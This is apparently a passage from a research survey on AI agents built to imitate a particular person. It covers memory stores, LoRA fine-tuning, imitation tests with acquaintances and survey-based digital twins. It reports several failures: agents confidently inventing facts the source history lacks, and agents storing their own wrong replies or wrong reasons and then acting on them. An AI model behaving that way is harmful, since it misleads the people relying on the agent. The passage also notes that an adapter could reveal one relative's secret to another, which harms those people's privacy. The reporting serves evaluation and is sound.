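Because a wrong answer doesn't show which step failed, Tao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *DyadMem*, scored the steps separately for 20 models, using more than 3,000 generated histories of users and their assistants. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 96 percent of questions correctly when given the right memories, but only 70 percent when it had to build and search its own store. Kimi K3 fell from 95 to 75 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 85 to 42 percent, partly because it often declined to answer. These systems remember a user instead of imitating anyone, but they write, update and search a store in the same way as agents that imitate a person.

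The systems failed to save much of the information. The open models captured 15 percent of the memories that annotators had marked as worth keeping, and the proprietary ones 18 percent. They did best on explicit rules about how the assistant should work, and much worse on facts and one-off events, which are most of what an imitation agent needs. Suppose Joan's letter about her honeymoon mentions a suitcase left on the train. If the system saves only "honeymoon in the Lake District", her agent can't answer a question about the suitcase, however good its search is. GPT-5.6 Sol captured only 13 percent of the marked memories but still got 70 percent of the questions right, so a missing memory doesn't always lead to a wrong answer.

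Other memories are stored, but the search misses them. *MemGuard* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) traced errors on LoCoMo to the first step that went wrong. When the conversation contained the answer, 64 percent of the errors began in retrieval. In CloneMem, search did worst on questions about gradual change, because their evidence is spread over many documents. Answering "How did you come to forgive your sister?" might require five letters from four different years, none of which contains the word "forgive".

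A search can also return a passage that is no longer true. *STALE* (Chao, Bai et al., 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a later remark undermines an earlier one without mentioning it. In one, a user who cycles to work every day reports months later that they have broken a leg. Three questions then test whether the system has noticed. One asks whether the user still cycles to work, one requests a bicycle maintenance plan, which assumes they do, and one requests a commuting plan for the week. The best system got 55 percent of such questions right. Systems often retrieved the newer remark but didn't apply it.

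An old letter in Joan's record might say that she swims in the lake every morning, and a later one might describe a hip operation. Deleting the old letter would be wrong, because she did once swim every morning. *PACMI* (2026) notes that an outdated memory can remain valid as history. Models are also poor at choosing what to delete; in Tao and colleagues' tests, about four out of five of the models' deletions were wrong. Dating every entry is safer and lets the builder choose which period of Joan's life the agent should speak from.

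Finally, an agent can fail to use the right passage even when it is in the context window. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) studied agents that carry out tasks with software tools. The retrieved memories included the current value in 55 episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. Better retrieval hardly changed this.

CloneMem has an example closer to imitation. Lao Shen's daughter asks whether he is unhappy and says she is afraid her parents will divorce. He usually hides his feelings, but this time he admits that he is unhappy. A friend later asks what would have happened if he had brushed her off. The diary entry about their talk was in the agent's context window, so the agent could have answered that she would have gone on hiding her fear of a divorce. Instead it chose an answer about a father who keeps lecturing his daughter on her grades and hires a counsellor. Hu and colleagues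 think the model fell back on a familiar story about strict fathers. This error is worrying in an imitation agent because the answer sounds plausible but replaces what was particular to Lao Shen.

### When an invention becomes a memory

Besides losing or misusing true information, a memory system can save false information, which may come from the agent itself. In an example from *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025), an assistant congratulates a user and says it remembers that two friends, Linda and Mark, had supported them. The user thanks it and refers to "my friends Linda and Joseph", but the memory system stores Mark.

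Writing the memory can also introduce errors. Ha and colleagues also looked at cases in which the system answered a question that the conversation didn't answer. In 98 percent of these, the problem began when unsupported or overgeneralised content was written to the store. Nobody had planted these errors, but LoCoMo's conversations are between two people, so they show a model distorting what others said, not saving its own inventions. *The Memory Trap* (2026) gives an example of such a distortion, in which a user's "go ahead, no need to check with me" becomes a standing rule never to ask for confirmation. Similarly, a note that Joan didn't want a phone call one Sunday because of a christening could turn into a dislike of Sunday calls.

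*ConsistencyGate* (2026) points out that a false entry can match a question as well as a true one, so a search that works well will keep returning it. Zou compares the agent's trust in what it has stored to the misinformation effect in people, where a wrong detail heard after an event becomes part of someone's memory of it. *Honest Lying* (2026) describes agents that write down the wrong reason for failing at a task and keep acting on it even though the task contradicts it.

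Saving an agent's replies can also reinforce its mistakes. Suppose the search misses Joan's letter about her honeymoon in the Lake District, and her agent tells her niece that the honeymoon was in Lisbon. The software saves that reply. When a cousin asks, the search finds the saved reply, the agent repeats it, and the software saves it again. After ten such conversations, ten entries mention Lisbon and one mentions the Lake District. If the window has room for five passages, the letter may never appear in it again.

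In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a deliberately simple version of this loop. They filled a store with true and false records. At each step, a model read a few records at random, answered a question and added its answer to the store. Nothing was ever deleted. The stores rarely stayed mixed; either true or false records came to dominate, and the first few steps usually determined which. Larger models were no better at keeping false records from taking over, which happened in most runs with frontier models and in all 20 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

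Prior knowledge gave models some protection against false records. In a version of the test that used real facts, when every retrieved record was false, models copied the falsehood 71 percent of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41 percent for those they knew best. A model knows nothing in advance about Joan's honeymoon, so it would have little basis for rejecting a false record that says Lisbon.

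The researchers planted the false records, often as a majority, and make no claim about how common the problem is in working systems. They retrieved records at random, and ranking them by similarity instead changed the results substantially. The experiment shows that a store can corrupt itself in this way, but nobody seems to have measured how often this happens in imitation agents.

It also affects which safeguards are likely to work. *ConsistencyGate* proposes saving an entry only if the conversation it came from supports it. That would catch the mistake about Mark, since the user had named Joseph, but not the one about Lisbon, because the transcript does contain the agent's statement that Joan went there. In the experiment, a filter based on consistency raised the share of false records to 99 percent by favouring entries that agreed with the majority. Labels recording each entry's source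 made no difference unless they were related to whether the entry was true. They would be for Joan's agent, since her letters are a far better guide to her life than the agent's own replies.

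## What does training on a person's own messages add?

The methods in the last two sections change only the text the model reads, not its weights. That works for a fact such as Joan's honeymoon in the Lake District, but less well for her manner. Her bluntness is a pattern across her letters that no single letter captures, and an instruction to be blunt conflicts with habits the model learned when it was trained as an assistant. Fine-tuning on what Joan wrote can change those habits.

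### Pairs of context and reply

The builder first cuts Joan's message history into examples. Each one consists of a conversation up to some point and the reply she really sent. Suppose her niece wrote that her train was cancelled and she might be late tomorrow, and Joan answered, "Fine. Bring bread." The niece's message is the context x, and Joan's answer is the target y. Training adjusts the weights to raise

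Σ log P(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}), summed over the tokens t of the reply

This is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to Joan's exact words in that context. An assistant not trained on her messages would probably reply with sympathy and an offer to look up other trains. After training on thousands of such examples, the model is more likely to give short answers in general, including to messages Joan never received.

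In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) treated a gap of more than six hours as the end of a conversation and removed spam, very long messages and one-sided exchanges. Their average example had about 570 tokens of context and 20 tokens of reply, so 500 examples contain roughly 10,000 tokens of the person's own words.

### LoRA

Changing every weight in a large model takes a lot of memory and produces a complete new copy of the model for each person. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which is now the usual choice for personal agents. It freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them:

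W' = W + BA

Here W is one of the model's weight matrices, with d rows and k columns. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank, r, is a small number such as 4 or 8. B starts filled with zeros, so BA is zero and the model initially behaves as before. Training then changes only A and B.

In GPT-3, the largest model in their tests, an attention matrix has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns:

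Full matrix: 12,288 × 12,288 = 150,994,944 numbers
LoRA with r = 4: (12,288 × 4) + (4 × 12,288) = 98,304 numbers

That is 1,536 times fewer, but the correction can respond to only four features of its input, because A condenses the 12,288 numbers that enter the matrix into four before B expands them again. The method assumes that adapting a model rarely needs more than this, and in most of the tests it did about as well as changing all the weights.

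Developers call the trained A and B matrices an adapter. For GPT-3 an adapter takes up about 35 megabytes, while the whole model takes 350 gigabytes. A company with a hundred imitation agents could keep one copy of the model and swap in the right adapter for each conversation.

### Why a manner is easier to learn than a date

Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) ran two experiments with Gemini 1.5 Pro in *From Style to Facts*. In the first, they rewrote a chatbot's replies in ten tones, such as sarcastic and melancholic, and for each tone trained a separate version of Gemini on 500 to 700 exchanges. Another model then matched new replies to the right tone 96 percent of the time. In the second, they trained Gemini on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sport in 2024, after the period covered by its original training data. It correctly answered only 11 percent of questions about the articles.

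People often conclude that fine-tuning teaches style and can't teach facts. Zhao and his co-authors disagree. They trained nearly 700 more models to separate the possible reasons, and found several:

- **Quantity.** Accuracy fell as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, even though the training material grew in proportion. A tone is very little information by comparison.
- **Numbers.** Models learned numerical facts less well than other facts. They usually produced a number of the right size but the wrong value, such as 912 donors when the answer was 578.
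- **Format.** Questions with answers taught facts much better than articles did, even when the test was to fill in a gap in an article.

With these factors held constant, facts about a character the model was meant to play were about as hard to learn as facts about the outside world.

This explains why Joan's messages teach her manner so well. Nearly every reply is another example of her brevity. Her wedding date may appear only once, in a letter to a friend who already knew the story, and that letter looks nothing like her niece's question. A builder could turn such facts into questions and answers, but would then have to write Joan's answers for her. Even then, the agent might not be able to use the facts well. Zhao and colleagues found that models reasoned poorly with facts from fine-tuning, so an agent that can give the year of Joan's wedding may not work out whether she was married when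 her brother emigrated.

Teaching facts this way can also make an agent too willing to answer. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, taught a small model between 1 and 3,000 new facts. It learned up to 500 almost perfectly, although they tested it on the same questions they had used for training. But it got worse at other questions and became less likely to decline to answer. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (2026) describes a similar fault in adapters trained on one user's history. They captured the user's style but confidently filled in facts that the history didn't contain.

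### Judges who know the person

Shi and colleagues built agents imitating 12 people and tested whether the agents could fool 114 acquaintances of those people. The participants held three-minute text chats, each with either the real person or an agent. After each chat, they judged whether their partner was human, rated how human it seemed from 1 to 7, and learned whether they were right. Some chats were about general topics, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and others were about personal ones, such as a favourite holiday.

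The fine-tuned agents used Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA adapters. The prompted agents used larger commercial models, which received 15 to 38 sample messages from a real chat. Most agents had a three-layer memory. A model condensed old conversations into individual memories, combined related memories into broader ones, and then wrote general entries, such as one covering a person's quiz competitions from 2018 to 2020. During a chat, a second model read all the general entries, chose the relevant ones and opened the memories beneath them. It could also search by similarity, and it passed up to seven memories to the agent.

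| Partner | Judged human | Rating, general topics | Rating, personal topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted, layered memory | 5.4% | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| o1, prompted, layered memory | 12.5% | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted, layered memory | 25.0% | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Llama, 500 examples, layered memory | 25.4% | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Llama, 4,000 examples, layered memory | 35.1% | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| Llama, all examples, no memory | 42.1% | 3.5 | 3.5 |
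| Llama, all examples, simple search | 40.8% | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Llama, all examples, layered memory | 44.4% | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| The real person | 70.5% | 4.4 | 5.1 |

Participants mistook the real person for an AI in almost three out of ten chats, so even a perfect imitation would score only about 71 percent. The best agent scored within 26 points of that.

Most of its success came from training. Adding the layered memory to the fully trained model raised the pass rate by only 2.3 points, and both rates have standard errors of nearly five points, so the true gain could be zero. Memory may have helped on personal topics, where the average rating rose from 3.5 to 4.2, but the rating on general topics fell slightly. The agents sometimes forced a remembered detail into a conversation where it didn't belong.

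The trained agents had their own problem of abruptly changing the subject or their opinion. Shi and colleagues think the training data caused this. People often text about something that has just happened, such as a match on television, but the transcript doesn't show the event. A model trained on such messages may learn that replies need not follow from earlier messages. Training all the weights seemed to make the problem worse than LoRA did, though this was an informal observation.

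Pass rates can also hide contradictions and doubtful facts, because a convincing manner can easily outweigh them in a three-minute chat. When asked which class it had regularly skipped, one trained agent said it had skipped an insane number of classes and then, in the same turn, that it hadn't skipped any. The participant was certain it was human. Another agent, without a memory, said it had bought a 4K camera and later sold it. Its partner didn't remember the person being interested in photography but still judged it human, with a rating of 6.

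Knowing someone well didn't necessarily help people judge the agent's messages. Even friends and siblings struggled if they rarely texted the person. People who texted the person often, or had more experience with AI, did better. Joan's sister, who phones every Sunday, might be a worse judge of her agent's messages than a colleague who texts her daily.

The comparison between training and prompting has two weaknesses. Shi and colleagues didn't test Llama with a prompt alone, so the two approaches always ran on different models. The models also all date from 2024. The 25 percent figure is for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a few dozen sample messages, and a current model could read thousands in its context window and might do much better.

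### One volunteer and ten years of messages

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, compared training and retrieval on the same model, Qwen2.5-7B. A volunteer gave them 72,652 private messages spanning about ten years, which came to 1.16 million tokens of training text. They built five agents, one of which had only a LoRA adapter. Two had no adapter but searched the archive, one by plain similarity and the other with A-Mem, the system of linked notes. The last two had an adapter and also searched the archive, one by each method.

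The volunteer and the agents replied to 60 prompts, half small talk and half questions about opinions. Judges then ranked the replies by how likely each was to have come from the volunteer. Seven judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years, and five were strangers who had read a short profile.

The strangers ranked replies from the untrained model with A-Mem above the volunteer's own, but the acquaintances ranked the volunteer's replies first more often than any agent's. A stranger can only judge whether a reply suits the profile, and a real person's offhand answer may suit it less well than a model's. High rankings from strangers are therefore weak evidence that an agent imitates the person faithfully.

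The acquaintances also preferred the agents that combined both methods. The adapter with plain search beat search alone in 69 percent of comparisons and the adapter alone in 61 percent. The adapter helped mostly with small talk, where brevity and phrasing matter, while retrieval helped mostly with opinions. Guo and colleagues call this a trade-off between style and substance, although the combined agents show that an agent can have both.

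One prompt asked whether the volunteer preferred big cities or the slower life of smaller ones. The volunteer chose big cities, because you meet all kinds of people there. The agents answered as follows:

| Agent | Answer |
|---|---|
| Adapter only | Both have their appeal; what about you? |
| A-Mem only | Leans towards big cities, but sometimes wants the quiet of a small town |
| Adapter and A-Mem | Small cities are too slow; would rather work elsewhere |

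The adapter alone gave a casual reply with no opinion. A-Mem alone retrieved the opinion but hedged it as an assistant would. The combined agent stated the volunteer's preference about as directly as the volunteer had, but gave a different reason for it.

Another example raises doubts about the substance of the agents' answers. When asked about favourite films, three agents imitating the same volunteer each described a different taste. The agent with only an adapter named mysteries and science fiction, the one with plain search named action and fantasy, and the combined agent named science fiction.

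Guo and colleagues also varied how much of the archive the agent with the adapter and A-Mem could draw on, from the latest year to all ten years. Automatic scores rose up to about eight years of messages and then levelled off or fell slightly, perhaps because the oldest messages reflected habits the volunteer had since dropped. These scores mostly count words and phrases shared with the volunteer's real replies, and no acquaintance judged the replies in this comparison. For another person, scores could stop rising much earlier or later, depending on how much that person wrote and changed over the years.

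With one volunteer, the experiment can show that strangers and friends may reach opposite verdicts on the same replies, but not how often this happens or how large the gap usually is. The statistical tests don't solve this, because more rankings of the same person's replies wouldn't show whether the result holds for other people. The experiment also used a 7-billion-parameter model, which is relatively poor at picking up a style from examples in its prompt, so training had more to add than it would with a stronger model. The division between style and substance is more credible than the exact percentages, since it fits both the experiments of Zhao and colleagues and the ratings in *IMPersona*.

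### Would examples in the prompt do as well?

Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, tested the simplest alternative to training. They gave six models five texts by an ordinary writer and a summary of a sixth, and asked for the sixth text in that writer's style. The 400 writers came from collections of news, emails, forum posts and blogs. A separate program, trained to recognise whether two texts have the same author, compared each imitation with the original. Gemini 2.0 Flash's imitations passed at these rates:

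| Genre | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| News | 94% | 97% |
| Email | 86% | 96% |
| Forum posts | 53% | 66% |
| Blogs | 10% | 21% |

The model did nearly as well on news without seeing any of the journalist's work, so the topic and the conventions of news writing probably account for most of its high scores there. Examples of the writer's work helped more with blogs, but four out of five imitations still failed. Joan's messages are surely closer to a blog than to a news report.

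Giving the models ten examples instead of two made little difference. Choosing examples on the same topic as the new text made the imitations worse. For emails, the average pass rate over three models fell from 95 to 81 percent. Retrieval picks passages because they share a topic with the question, so the letters Joan's agent retrieves about her honeymoon may be poor samples of how she writes. A builder should choose varied writing samples separately.

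Wang and colleagues left out fine-tuning because they thought most users have too few texts and a separate model for each user costs too much. Their experiment therefore shows a weakness of short prompts, but not whether training would fix it. They also used no human judges, and newer models may imitate people better.

An agent with a much longer prompt can be convincing without fine-tuning. Wellyanto and colleagues built an agent from one author's messages using Gemini 1.5 Pro, with about 25,000 tokens of his old messages in each prompt. In ten-minute chats, a friend of the author talked with the agent and a human at the same time and had to pick out the author. These judges chose the agent in 7 of 10 rounds when the human was another friend imitating the author, and in 7 of 20 when the human was the author himself. If judges couldn't tell the agent from the author, they would choose it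 in about half of the rounds against him. With so few rounds, neither result differs reliably from chance.

The judges complained mostly about exaggeration. The agent used too many emojis, repeated the same greeting three times, and wrote "let's gooooo" early in a conversation, when the author usually saves it for the end. It also let an insult pass when the author would have pushed back. The agent had picked up the author's habits but not how often or when he uses them. In principle, training on real replies should help with this, because the examples include the replies in which he didn't use an emoji. Nobody seems to have compared the two methods on the same person with a current model.

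### Does a trained agent drift less?

If an agent drifts because its instructions lose influence as a conversation grows, an agent that has learned Joan's manner through fine-tuning should stay closer to her for longer. Merrill and Srivastava (2025) offer some evidence in *Point of Order*. They collected recordings of a court of appeals, a school board and a district council, identified the speakers, and fine-tuned three large models to speak as the participants. They then simulated whole meetings and compared the fine-tuned agents with agents that were given only profiles and sample remarks.

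They used two kinds of classifier, programs trained on the real transcripts. The first estimated whether a remark could have come from the intended speaker. The second had to pick its speaker from everyone in the meeting. To measure drift, Merrill and Srivastava compared scores in the first and last tenths of each simulation. In the simplest version of the experiment, the results were:

| Model | Plausible for the speaker, untrained → trained | Change in correct attribution, untrained | Change in correct attribution, trained |
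|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.26 → 0.51 | −0.18 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.38 → 0.58 | −0.04 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.33 → 0.56 | −0.10 | +0.10 |

In this comparison, the trained and untrained agents ran on the same models, and training clearly made the agents more like their speakers. The evidence that training reduces drift is weaker. Trained GPT and Qwen agents held their identities better than untrained ones, but trained Llama agents did slightly worse. The first classifier's scores changed little over a meeting and followed no clear pattern. The averages cover only three institutions, and some have standard errors as large as the differences between the averages.

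The trained agents often became more recognisable as the meeting went on. Merrill and Srivastava suggest that this is because the training examples all contained earlier dialogue, so the later part of a meeting resembled them more than the start did. But the agents could read only the latest 1,024 tokens of the meeting, so they never saw a long transcript that might weaken the effect of their instructions. The experiment therefore doesn't test what would happen in the niece's long chat. More encouragingly, removing the speaker's profile or the whole system prompt lowered the untrained agents' scores sharply and the trained agents' much less.

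Training for a persona doesn't guarantee coherent conversation. Both fine-tuned groups scored low in Kim and colleagues' interrogations, and Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?*, found that training made conversations worse. They built agents of 710 people from recorded video calls between strangers, had pairs of agents talk, and used the results to predict how much the two real people had liked each other. In an exploratory second round, predictions from prompted agents correlated at 0.28 with the real ratings, compared with 0.13 for agents with a LoRA adapter trained on the participants' speech. The trained agents repeated whole sentences in 74 percent of calls, compared with 6 percent for the untrained ones and none for the real people.

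All 710 people shared that adapter, and each contributed only about 1,200 words, so this wasn't a test of an adapter made for one person. The result still shows that a builder should read the agent's conversations as well as measure how closely its wording resembles the source person's.

### Small archives, new facts and deletion

Many people have left few messages, or the wrong kind. In *IMPersona*, a small model trained on 500 examples matched Claude, and training on 13,000 raised its pass rate well above Claude's. Joan may have written 200 letters and almost no texts, and a model trained on her letters might answer a quick question with three paragraphs and a signature.

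Cho and Cheong (2026), in *Personality Latents*, need less data from each person because they learn most of the system from thousands of other people. They describe each new person with just 128 numbers, which a shared network converts into a prefix that the model reads before the prompt. Fitting those numbers to between 8 and 64 of the person's posts takes about 30 seconds. To test the method, they asked the model everyday questions and tried to infer from its answers which personality type the person had declared on a forum. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this scored 0.75, compared with 0.59 when they put five posts in the prompt instead. On two other groups of people, with a different personality test, the results were only slightly better than chance. The method may convey a general trait, such as being reserved, but 128 numbers can hold little detail about the person's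 experiences.

A trained agent also goes out of date. If Joan moves house, a builder can correct the memory store in a minute, while the adapter still reflects years of messages about the old address. Shi and colleagues found that participants could reliably expose the agents by asking about current events or where the person was at that moment. Retraining is cheap, costing them less than five dollars in computing per agent, but a few messages about the new house may not outweigh hundreds about the old one, and the builder has to test the agent again each time. An adapter also works only with the model it was trained on, so when that model is withdrawn, the builder has to train a new adapter. Cho and Cheong's numbers are easier to move to another model, though the builder has to train a new network to convert them.

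Deleting data is harder still, because training spreads a letter's influence over many weights, whereas a builder can find and erase the letter in a memory store. *Separable Expert Architecture* (2026) points out that it is unclear how to remove one person's contribution from weights shaped by thousands of people's data. It proposes giving each user a separate adapter of 2 to 5 megabytes, which a company can delete whole. That works if Joan wants her agent gone, but if her niece wants just her own messages removed, the builder has to delete Joan's adapter and train another without them.

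Such requests are likely, because a message archive always involves other people. The archive that Wellyanto and colleagues used included 2,949 other people, most of whom had never agreed to take part. The researchers removed names, used the messages only for retrieval, and planned to destroy them when the study ended. Shi and colleagues, who did train on messages, left out everyone who hadn't consented.

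An adapter also can't keep one relative's secrets from another, because it is active in everyone's sessions. If Joan once congratulated her niece on a secret pregnancy, the agent could mention it to the niece's mother. The safest course is to remove such messages before training.

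## How closely do the agents match the person's own answers?

To measure fidelity, researchers ask the source person and the agent the same questions and count how often the answers match. Surveys work well for this because every question has a fixed set of answers and the person can easily take the survey again.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024; revised in November 2026 with a newer model) reports one of the largest tests of how closely agents match people's own answers. In the summer of 2024, 1,052 American adults each talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer, which asked 99 scripted questions about their lives, work, health and politics, and about 80 follow-up questions of its own. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances,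 filled in a personality questionnaire and played five games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 some of this material about a person and asked it to predict that person's survey answers. They dropped 27 survey questions that nearly repeated an interview question, which left 150. When the prompt included a person's survey answers, the researchers left out the ones the model had to predict.

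### Two readings of 72.8 percent

| Source of the answers | Exact matches | As a share of people's own retest | Distance closed between commonest answer and retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer, given for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Agent with the person's short self-description | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Agent with demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Agent with other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
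| Agent with the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Agent with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The third column divides each score by the people's own retest agreement. The 2024 version of the study, which used GPT-4o, reported 85 percent on this measure, a figure that other papers still repeat. For the best agent the division now gives

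72.8 / 79.5 = 0.92

This sounds close to perfect, but on the same measure, giving everyone the commonest answer scores 75 percent, and that takes no knowledge of anyone in particular. The last column therefore starts from there:

(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 13.5 / 20.2 = 0.67

The agents close about two thirds of the distance. This is a fairer way to judge an imitation agent, because learning what most people think doesn't require imitating a specific person. It also shows that five demographic facts (age, race, gender, party and ideology) add almost nothing.

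Even two thirds may be too high, because an agent can match a person's answers more often than the person does on a retest, as the tea example showed. If a person's two answers to a question are independent draws from the same probabilities, an agent that always chose the most likely answer could match at most √0.795, or about 89 percent, of the person's answers. Measured against that limit, the best agents have closed 45 percent of the distance.

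The researchers ran the agents a second time for 200 people. Agents with both kinds of record repeated 95 percent of their answers, while the people had repeated 80 percent of theirs.

Some of the agents' fidelity also depends on the day the person answered. When scored against answers people gave two weeks later, the best agents fell from 72.8 to 70.7 percent, while agents given only the interview lost less than a percentage point. The survey answers in the best agents' prompts came from the same sitting as the answers they had to predict, so they may partly reflect the person's mood that day.

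### Why the gap remains

Failed retrieval can't explain the rest of the gap, because every prompt included the full interview transcript, which averages fewer than 12,000 words, including the interviewer's. In a trial with 64 participants, raising the model's reasoning effort from medium to maximum didn't change its accuracy.

The agents probably miss some answers because the interviews often don't contain them. Park and colleagues had Opus 5.5 read 200 transcripts and look for each person's answers to the 150 questions. It found about 10 percent of the answers stated directly and another 31 percent implied. For example, one participant had been on disability for about 17 years, which implies having no supervisor at work. For questions about social and moral attitudes, only 24 percent of the answers were stated or implied. The agent has to guess the rest from what similar people tend to think.

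Longer transcripts of the same kind would probably improve accuracy little. Deleting a random 80 percent of each transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent, and replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary lowered it to 68.7 percent. Summaries seemed to lower accuracy more in the CloneMem test, which uses invented lives, but its questions were about particular events.

Opus 5.5 predicted people's answers more accurately than the older GPT-4o, with or without the interview. Accuracy rose from 65.6 to 69.4 percent with the interview, and from 56.2 to 60.4 percent with only demographics. The interview added about nine points with either model, so the improvement did not come from making better use of the interviews.

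Park and colleagues raised accuracy further by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, with LoRA on participants' interviews and survey answers. On participants it had not seen in training, the model's accuracy rose from 69.0 to 75.2 percent, closing 79 percent of the gap shown in the table. When the training examples contained only demographics, its accuracy was 62.2 percent.

Unlike the personal adapters in the last section, this model learned from hundreds of other people's answers to the test questions, so it could pick up which interview remarks go with which answers. A builder working for Joan's family doesn't have other people's answers to her niece's questions.

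### Personality and money

The personality questionnaire measures five traits, such as extraversion, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Agents given both the interview and the survey answers missed people's scores by 0.47 points on average. Predicting the average score for everyone would miss by 0.65 points, and people's own scores differed by 0.30 points when they took the questionnaire a second time. The agents therefore closed about half of the gap between predicting the average and matching people as closely as they matched themselves.

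They made no progress on the games. In one, a player decides how much of five dollars to share with a stranger. In another, four players choose how much to pay into a common pot that the experimenters double. With every choice converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the errors were:

- people repeating the games: 0.21
- the average choice, given for everyone: 0.28
- agents with demographics: 0.27
- agents with interviews and survey answers: 0.29

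The fine-tuned model did a little better, at 0.24, by predicting nearly the same choices for everyone. The interviews gave a basis for inferring a person's choice in only about 5 percent of cases. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews show how people see themselves but not how they act when money is at stake.

### Funhouse mirrors

Researchers who simulate survey respondents call such agents digital twins. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) provides data for more than 2,000 of them, from participants who answered over 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other topics in four rounds. In a first test, the agents were about 72 percent accurate, which is 88 percent of the accuracy people reached when they answered the same questions again. But the agents reproduced only about half of the effects that experiments had found in the same people.

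Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, put the same agents through a harder test. They invited the participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a particular article or to apply for a particular job. Each agent ran on GPT-4.1, with all of its person's earlier answers in the prompt. Accuracy here means closeness:

accuracy = 1 − |agent's answer − person's answer| / range of the scale

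On a scale from 1 to 7, an agent that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.83. For each outcome, Peng and colleagues also calculated the correlation across people, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had agents that gave higher answers too.

| What the model had | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| No information about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
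| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Over 500 of the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Agents given the 500 answers were no more accurate than agents given 14 demographic facts. The answers did improve the correlation, but a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only 4 percent of the variation between people.

Peng and colleagues describe five distortions:

1. The agents differ too little from one another. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average were closer to those of a model with no personal information than to the person's.
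2. They lean on stereotypes. Their answers were closer still to those of agents that had only demographic facts.
3. They represent some people better than others. Accuracy was higher for people with more education and income, and for those with moderate politics and religious habits.
4. They have leanings of their own. They trusted other people more than their human counterparts did and were more accepting of algorithms in hiring.
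5. They are too rational and know too much. On questions with a correct answer, they tended to be right where people were wrong.

The first two are partly due to noise. People's answers vary from one day to the next, so even an excellent agent would often miss them by a little. Two versions of the same model don't have this day-to-day variation, so they will naturally look alike.

Whether the agents vary too little also depends on what they are for. A realistic crowd needs agents that vary as much as people do, but the best guesses about individuals vary less. If guesses correlate at 0.2 with people's answers, squared error is smallest when the spread of the guesses is a fifth of the spread of the answers. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) found that the typical spread of the agents' answers in the same data was 63 percent of people's, which is too wide for predicting individuals'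 answers.

This helps explain the main finding of Ahn and colleagues. In all four public datasets they examined, including this one and Twin-2K-500, giving everyone the average human answer to a question beat the agents, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. They then used questions that the Twin-2K-500 participants had answered twice to split up what makes one person's answer differ from the average:

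| Part of the difference from the average answer | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| A general tendency to answer high or low | 6.4% |
| A lasting view on the particular question | 54.8% |
| Noise that changes by the next time | 38.8% |

Suppose Joan trusts most institutions slightly less than other people do, but trusts her town council far less because of an old quarrel over a footpath. Her extra distrust of the council belongs in the second row, which is by far the largest source of lasting differences. The agents recovered only about a tenth of the differences in that row, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58 percent. If Joan's family is likely to ask the agent about the council, it would help if the builder asked Joan about it first.

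### Why the two studies differ

Park and colleagues' agents beat the most common answer by more than 13 points, while Peng and colleagues' agents barely beat a model that had no information about the person. The studies' measures explain part of the difference. The earlier version of Park and colleagues' study reported high correlations, but calculated them across questions for each person. Suppose Joan rates her trust in the fire brigade, newspapers and parliament at 9, 5 and 3, and her sister gives 8, 6 and 2. An agent that answers 8.5, 5.5 and 2.5 for both women has a correlation of 0.98 with each of them, even though its answers don't show which sister trusts newspapers more.

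Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, calculated both kinds of correlation for agents built from Twin-2K-500. The correlations were medium to large across the questions for one person, but most were below 0.30 across people for one question.

Park and colleagues now report correlations across people as well. For agents with only the interview, they were:

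| Questions | Agent and person | Person two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey, yes or no | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| General Social Survey, ordered answers | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Five personality traits | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Five economic games | 0.11 | 0.44 |

The two survey rows estimate the correlation between the attitudes underlying the answers, which is usually higher than the correlation between the answers themselves. Even so, most of these figures are far above Peng and colleagues' 0.20, so the choice of measure can't explain the whole difference.

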